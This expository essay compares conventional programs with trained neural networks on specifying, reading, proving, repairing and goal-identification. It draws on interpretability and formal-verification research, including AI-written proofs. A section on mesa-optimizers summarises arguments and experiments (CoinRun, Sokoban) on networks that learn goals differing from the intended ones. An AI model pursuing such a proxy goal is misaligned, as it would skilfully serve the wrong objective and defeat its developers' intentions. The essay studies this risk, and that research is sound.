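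*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) reports a broader comparison with tools, in which Astra attempted 1,461 problems that involved building, changing or analyzing small networks. It solved all 478 in which a program had constructed the weights, even when the researchers had shuffled and rescaled the units to hide the design. One set of these problems used networks with six counters, and Astra had to find when each output would start to repeat, which could be after more than 10¹³ steps. Astra read each counter's cycle from the weights and calculated the answer with the Chinese remainder theorem, without running the network.

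Of Astra's 243 failures, 241 involved trained weights, but training alone does not explain them. Among the problems with trained weights, Astra failed 31 percent of those whose answer depended on how the network would handle real data that Astra could not see, such as photographs, and only 6 percent of the rest. Weights specify what a network computes for any given image, but not which images it will receive. In the failures that Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani examined, Astra had usually relied on an assumption about the network or its inputs that it had not properly checked.

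A newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved 29 of 30 problems chosen from those on which the earlier model had performed worst, including 14 of the 15 that depended on unseen photographs. The earlier model had solved 13 of the 30.

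## What people can check in a program and in a learned procedure

A breadth-first search program and a trained network may return the same route from A to G, but with the program it is easier to state what it should do, read how it works, guarantee correct results on all inputs, repair faults and identify its goal. This advantage is smaller for large programs.

### Stating what it should do

For any map, start and destination, a route-finder must return a route with the fewest links or report that none exists. This statement of the task is a specification. It applies equally to a program and a network because it doesn't depend on how either one finds the route. But a programmer works from the specification itself, while gradient descent uses only training examples or rewards, which may not determine what should happen on other kinds of map.

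Some tasks, such as recognizing handwritten digits, have no exact specification, and ordinary software has similar cases. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can define correct behavior for an engine, but a good seat is partly a matter of taste. Wayne (2026) points out in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that verification requires a property to verify.

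A specification can also be wrong. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a language model that translated into formal mathematics the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 5 × 9 = 45. The translation restricted *x* to the natural numbers, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

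### Reading how it works

In a breadth-first search program, a reader can point to the line that updates the visited list. Decompiling small networks has produced similarly readable programs, but large language models are much harder to read because a single unit often responds to many unrelated inputs. Researchers therefore train a second network to reproduce part of the model's activity using units, called features, that each have a recognizable meaning. They read these features instead of the model's own units.

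*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tested how stable these readings are on five small language models. The researchers reworded sentences and compared the 20 strongest features before and after. They measured overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number that appeared in either list. If ten of the 20 features stay the same, the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33. Replacing one word with a synonym reduced the average overlap to between 0.37 and 0.79, depending on the model and the type of second network. Rephrasing the whole sentence reduced it to between 0.13 and 0.54. In one case, the features for a request about growing a pathogen changed from the biological sense of "culture" to workplace culture.

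Some of these changes may reflect real changes in the model's computation, which can vary with the wording. Substituting a synonym changed GPT-2's next-word prediction in 21 percent of cases.

### A guarantee for every map

The proof that breadth-first search finds a shortest route is short. A station's recorded distance is the number of links in the route that the program has noted for it. Station A has a recorded distance of 0, and every other station's recorded distance is one more than that of the station from which the program reached it.

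1. The program takes stations from the queue in order of recorded distance. At first, the queue holds only A. When the program takes a station at distance *k*, any others in the queue are at *k* or *k* + 1, in that order. The new stations are at *k* + 1 and go to the back, so the order is preserved.
2. No recorded distance is too small, because each one belongs to a real route.
3. Suppose that the program recorded too large a distance for some stations, or never found them. Let X be the one closest to A, *d* links away, and let Y be the station before X on a shortest route. Y is *d* − 1 links away, and its recorded distance is correct because X is the closest station with an error. When the program takes Y, it checks X. If X is new, it gets the distance *d*. If the program has already found X, it did so from a station that left the queue before Y. By step 1, that station's distance is at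 most *d* − 1, so X's is at most *d*. Either way, X has no error, which contradicts the assumption.

Every recorded distance is therefore correct on every finite map. The program can safely stop as soon as it finds G, because it never changes a recorded distance.

A similar proof for a network would need a counterpart to each step. Researchers would have to identify internal activity that represents distances or sets of reachable stations on every map, including untested ones. They would also have to show that each layer updates this activity correctly, even when imprecise attention or rounding introduces small errors, and that the output always follows a shortest route. The proof would also have to limit the size of the map, since a fixed number of layers can trace only a limited number of links.

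Ye and colleagues' proof for their simplified transformer and Cai and colleagues' complete check of an addition network meet part of this standard. By contrast, the evidence that path-finding transformers merge sets of reachable nodes comes from 2,000 test graphs, so it does not rule out failures on other graphs.

### Proofs drawn from a network's mechanism

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used their understanding of a network to prove how accurate it is. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with about 8,300 weights, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The networks averaged 99.92 percent accuracy.

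Each network gives more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by one. In the list 59, 59, 60, 59, the 60 therefore gets 3.4 / (3.4 + 3), or 53 percent, of the attention. In the list 10, 25, 60, 40, the 60 gets practically all of the attention.

The simplest way to prove the network's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists of four numbers. This gives the exact accuracy, but each additional number in the list multiplies the computation by at least 64.

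A shorter proof uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average, so a network that is right on certain simple lists must also be right on mixtures of them. For example, the proof can cover the list 10, 25, 60, 40 by checking only lists that keep 60 as the largest number and 40 at the end, with at most one other number from the original list, such as 10, 10, 60, 40 and 25, 25, 60, 40. The proof then has to check combinations of three numbers instead of four.

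Still shorter proofs use only two numbers at a time and the worst case for everything else, so their bounds can be far too pessimistic. Suppose two parts of the network add to the right answer's lead over a wrong one, and both depend on the same input number. For one value of that number they add 5 and 1, and for another, 1 and 5. The true lead is always 6, but taking each part's worst case separately gives only 1 + 1 = 2. Gross and colleagues reduced this gap by moving the average effect of one part into the other before taking the worst cases.

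| Proof | Approximate calculations per network | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Combinations of two, with averaging | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Combinations of two, without averaging | 2 million | 34.9% |

The shorter proofs need more knowledge of the mechanism. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be stronger when the simplified description matched the network more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats such proofs as a test of an explanation's quality.

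Small errors are the main obstacle in larger networks. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) bounds the error *ε* after layer *l* by

*ε*ₗ ≤ *K*ₗ *ε*ₗ₋₁ + *e*ₗ,

where *e*ₗ is the new error in that layer and *K*ₗ is the most by which the layer can magnify earlier errors. If every layer adds 0.1 and can double what came before, the bound is 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two and 102.3 after ten. The actual errors may largely cancel out, but a proof has to allow for the worst case unless someone can show why they do.

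Researchers have also had to write these proofs by hand for each network and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* presents a way to generate them from a set of features that describes all layers together. On a language model with 33 million weights, the method gave a useful guarantee for a single layer of one type but not for the whole model.

Other attempts run into similar limits:

- Ladner and Althoff proved limits on how far readable features can depart from the model's activity, one layer at a time. Retraining the features of one GPT-2 layer reduced the proven error by about 90 percent. Even so, they could guarantee that only two or three of the 20 strongest features would survive rewording.
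- *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to prove that an attention mechanism found on one input also operates on similar inputs. Its bounds become looser in wider networks, with a gap of 30.2 percentage points in one layer of GPT-2.
- Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, used an automatic solver to verify how small transformers close quotation marks and brackets. At the scale of GPT-2, Somani had to replace attention heads with short programs, and concluded that "we must build the object we can verify".

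### Proofs about ordinary software

Proving real software correct also once took years. seL4, the core of an operating system, has a machine-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of code do exactly what the specification requires. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists another early success, CompCert, a program that translates C code into machine instructions.

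AI has made such proofs much faster to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem, in which the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. These libraries had fuzz tests, which run a library on many automatically generated inputs to find crashes. The project turned these tests into theorems about all inputs under 64 MB. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, so testing could never cover them all.

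EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs guarantee that the program exits normally from each of 239 starting points, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, and prepared fixes.

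A small program called a proof checker tests every step of a proof, so nobody has to read it line by line. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that AI is well suited to writing proofs because the checker rejects anything the model makes up, and the model then has to try again.

People still have to read the theorem and its assumptions. These proofs rely on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. They cover crashes but not wrong results, so an image decoder that always returned a blank picture would pass. A transformer would also meet this standard easily, since a single pass through it is a fixed series of arithmetic operations, but it is difficult to prove that its answers are right.

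Kohli and Chaudhuri's *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (2026) describes a November 2026 project that covers more than crashes. Google DeepMind's AI agents proved the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to the machine instructions. This proof is also limited in scope, covering a test program for one-to-one messaging rather than Signal's whole code library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026). Keles suggests naming the properties that someone has proved instead of calling software "formally verified".

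Programs are easier to prove correct than trained networks, partly because programmers build them from parts with specific functions. For example, the proof of breadth-first search relies on a property of the queue that holds at every step. A trained network may have no property that holds exactly, only one that its activity usually comes close to satisfying.

### Repairing a fault

Suppose a programmer writes breadth-first search but takes stations from the back of the queue instead of the front. On the seven-station map, the faulty program still finds A–C–E–G. But from A to F it returns A–C–E–G–F, which is one link longer than A–B–D–F. Step 1 of the proof fails for this program, and that failure identifies the faulty line. Correcting that line fixes the program for every map.

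Researchers have repaired networks too, but with less control over the side effects. Strengthening the Sokoban network's kernels too much could trap it in bad plans, and steering the chess network away from safe moves made it fail some puzzles it had solved before. Changing a large program can also break something else. But if the program has a proof, its developers can check whether the proof still holds, whereas a network's developers can usually only run more tests.

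### Knowing what it aims at

Breadth-first search contains a line that checks whether the current station is the destination, and changing that line changes what the program looks for. A network trained to reach a destination may have no such line. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, argue that training could produce a network that searches for ways to reach a goal, and that this goal could differ from the intended one. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, and define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Their argument has five steps:

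1. **Search is useful when situations vary widely.** Training can store a good response for each of a few situations, but not for a huge number. A network that searches can work out a response when it needs one.
2. **Search is compact.** The directions through one long maze may take more space to describe than a general method for solving mazes. Training tends to favor simpler solutions, so it may find the general method.
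3. **Training can reach it.** Gradient descent changes weights gradually, so partly formed versions of the search must already improve the results.
4. **Training judges outputs, not goals.** Suppose every door in the training mazes is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward, and training cannot tell them apart.
5. **The difference appears later.** In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, a network with the second goal would skillfully find its way to the wrong thing.

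For the first step, Hubinger and colleagues give a simple model. Training has a total effort *P* to spend on *N* different situations. If the network also puts effort *x* into searching in each situation, and producing such a network costs *f*(*x*), then each situation receives

(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*.

If *P* = 1,000 and *f*(*x*) = *x*², the best choice with two situations is *x* = 1, and search contributes 1 of 500.5 units. With 40 situations, the best choice is *x* = 20, and search contributes 20 of 35 units, more than half. This toy model assumes that each situation needs a completely different response.

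They also expected that a network would probably have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well. Chess networks have since become very strong without a programmed search. Researchers have found look-ahead in one of them but no full tree search, so playing well may take less search than they expected.

A 2022 experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues gives direct evidence for step 4. They trained an agent on the video game CoinRun, with the coin always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. The agent behaved as though its goal was to reach the end of the level rather than the coin, but the experiment did not show that it searched for ways to get there.

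Taufeeque and colleagues claim that their Sokoban network is an actual mesa-optimizer. They argue that the strength of its path channels works like a learned measure of value, which differs from the training reward because it ignores path length. They describe this difference as benign.

There is strong evidence that the Sokoban network searches, but weaker evidence that it has a separate goal. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an objective represented inside the system. In this network, the same kernels extend paths and strengthen or weaken them, so researchers cannot point to a separate objective and replace it. The network chooses whichever path connects first, which is a reasonable but imperfect way to find a short one, so this habit may be a flaw in how it pursues the trained goal. A test like the blue doors would give more convincing evidence of a separate goal if the network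 skillfully pursued something other than solving the puzzle.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest hard-coding the search as one way to reduce the risk. If people program the search and train a network only to predict the reward, the network has less need to develop a search of its own, and training selects it directly for accurate predictions. But those predictions may still be wrong in new situations. For example, a network that has seen only red doors might predict a reward for any red object, and the programmed search would then lead the system to one.

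Chess provides mixed evidence for this proposal. Leela's programmed search often corrects the network's mistakes, but the network still learned to look ahead despite having that search.

### How far the contrast holds

Arguably, nobody fully understands a large program either, which weakens the claim that people can read programs but not networks. According to Keles, a complex system handles trillions of different kinds of events, and even formally verified systems have had bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) discusses faults that break a program's implicit rules. These faults rarely cause the failures that automatic tools detect, so a program can run without crashing and still do the wrong thing. But programmers can divide software into layers and check one part at a time, while nothing guarantees that a network's weights can be divided this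 way.

Another objection is that even if an explanation of a network passes the usual tests, other explanations may pass them too. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that different parts of a network could reproduce its behavior, and that several algorithms could match the same internal activity. One task was exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A program can compute it as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

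Whether an explanation is unique matters most when people want to know what a network is "really" doing, such as which goal it has. It matters less for a guarantee, because any explanation that leads to a valid proof is enough. Méloux and colleagues also suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it helps people predict and control the network.

Small networks may also be a poor guide to large ones. Gross and colleagues' transformers lack two standard components of language models, and each had a single simple task. Somani tried to isolate the mechanism for matching brackets at the scale of GPT-2, but the result was exact only when it included all 144 attention heads. Results from small networks therefore show that training can produce a readable algorithm, but not how often it does in large models.

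### Letting a learned system write the program

A third approach uses a learned system to find an algorithm and write it as ordinary code. People can then check the code without understanding the network that wrote it.

In 2023, Google DeepMind's FunSearch searched for large "cap sets", collections of points in which no three lie on a line. In the eight-dimensional version, each point has eight coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2. People wrote a program that goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one to the set unless it would complete a line. A language model wrote many versions of the function that sets the priorities, and an ordinary program ran them and kept the best for the model to improve. One version produced a set of 512 points, up from the previous record of 496.

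The set is easy to check. Any two points determine the third point on their line, which a computer can find by adding their coordinates, changing the signs and taking the remainders after division by 3. For example, in two dimensions, (0, 1) and (1, 1) give (2, 1). The 512 points form 130,816 pairs, and a computer can quickly confirm that none of the third points is in the set.

AlphaDev, another Google DeepMind system from 2023, used reinforcement learning to write machine instructions for sorting. Its program for sorting three numbers used 17 instructions instead of 18. The longer program calculated the smallest of *A*, *B* and *C* after it had already ensured that *B* was no larger than *C*. Taking the smaller of *A* and *B* gives the same result, so AlphaDev could leave out an instruction. A reader can check this shortcut in the code, but few people could find it in AlphaDev's weights.

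AlphaEvolve, a 2025 successor to FunSearch, can change whole programs instead of a single function. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method. People can verify the formula by expanding it algebraically.

AI can now write the proof along with the program. OpenNET reports that in the 2026 project with Theorem, AI also produced an interpreter for part of the Python language, using a verification tool called Verus. Kleppmann would prefer AI-written code with a proof to handcrafted code without one. The proof still depends on an exact specification, so this approach does not help with tasks that lack one.
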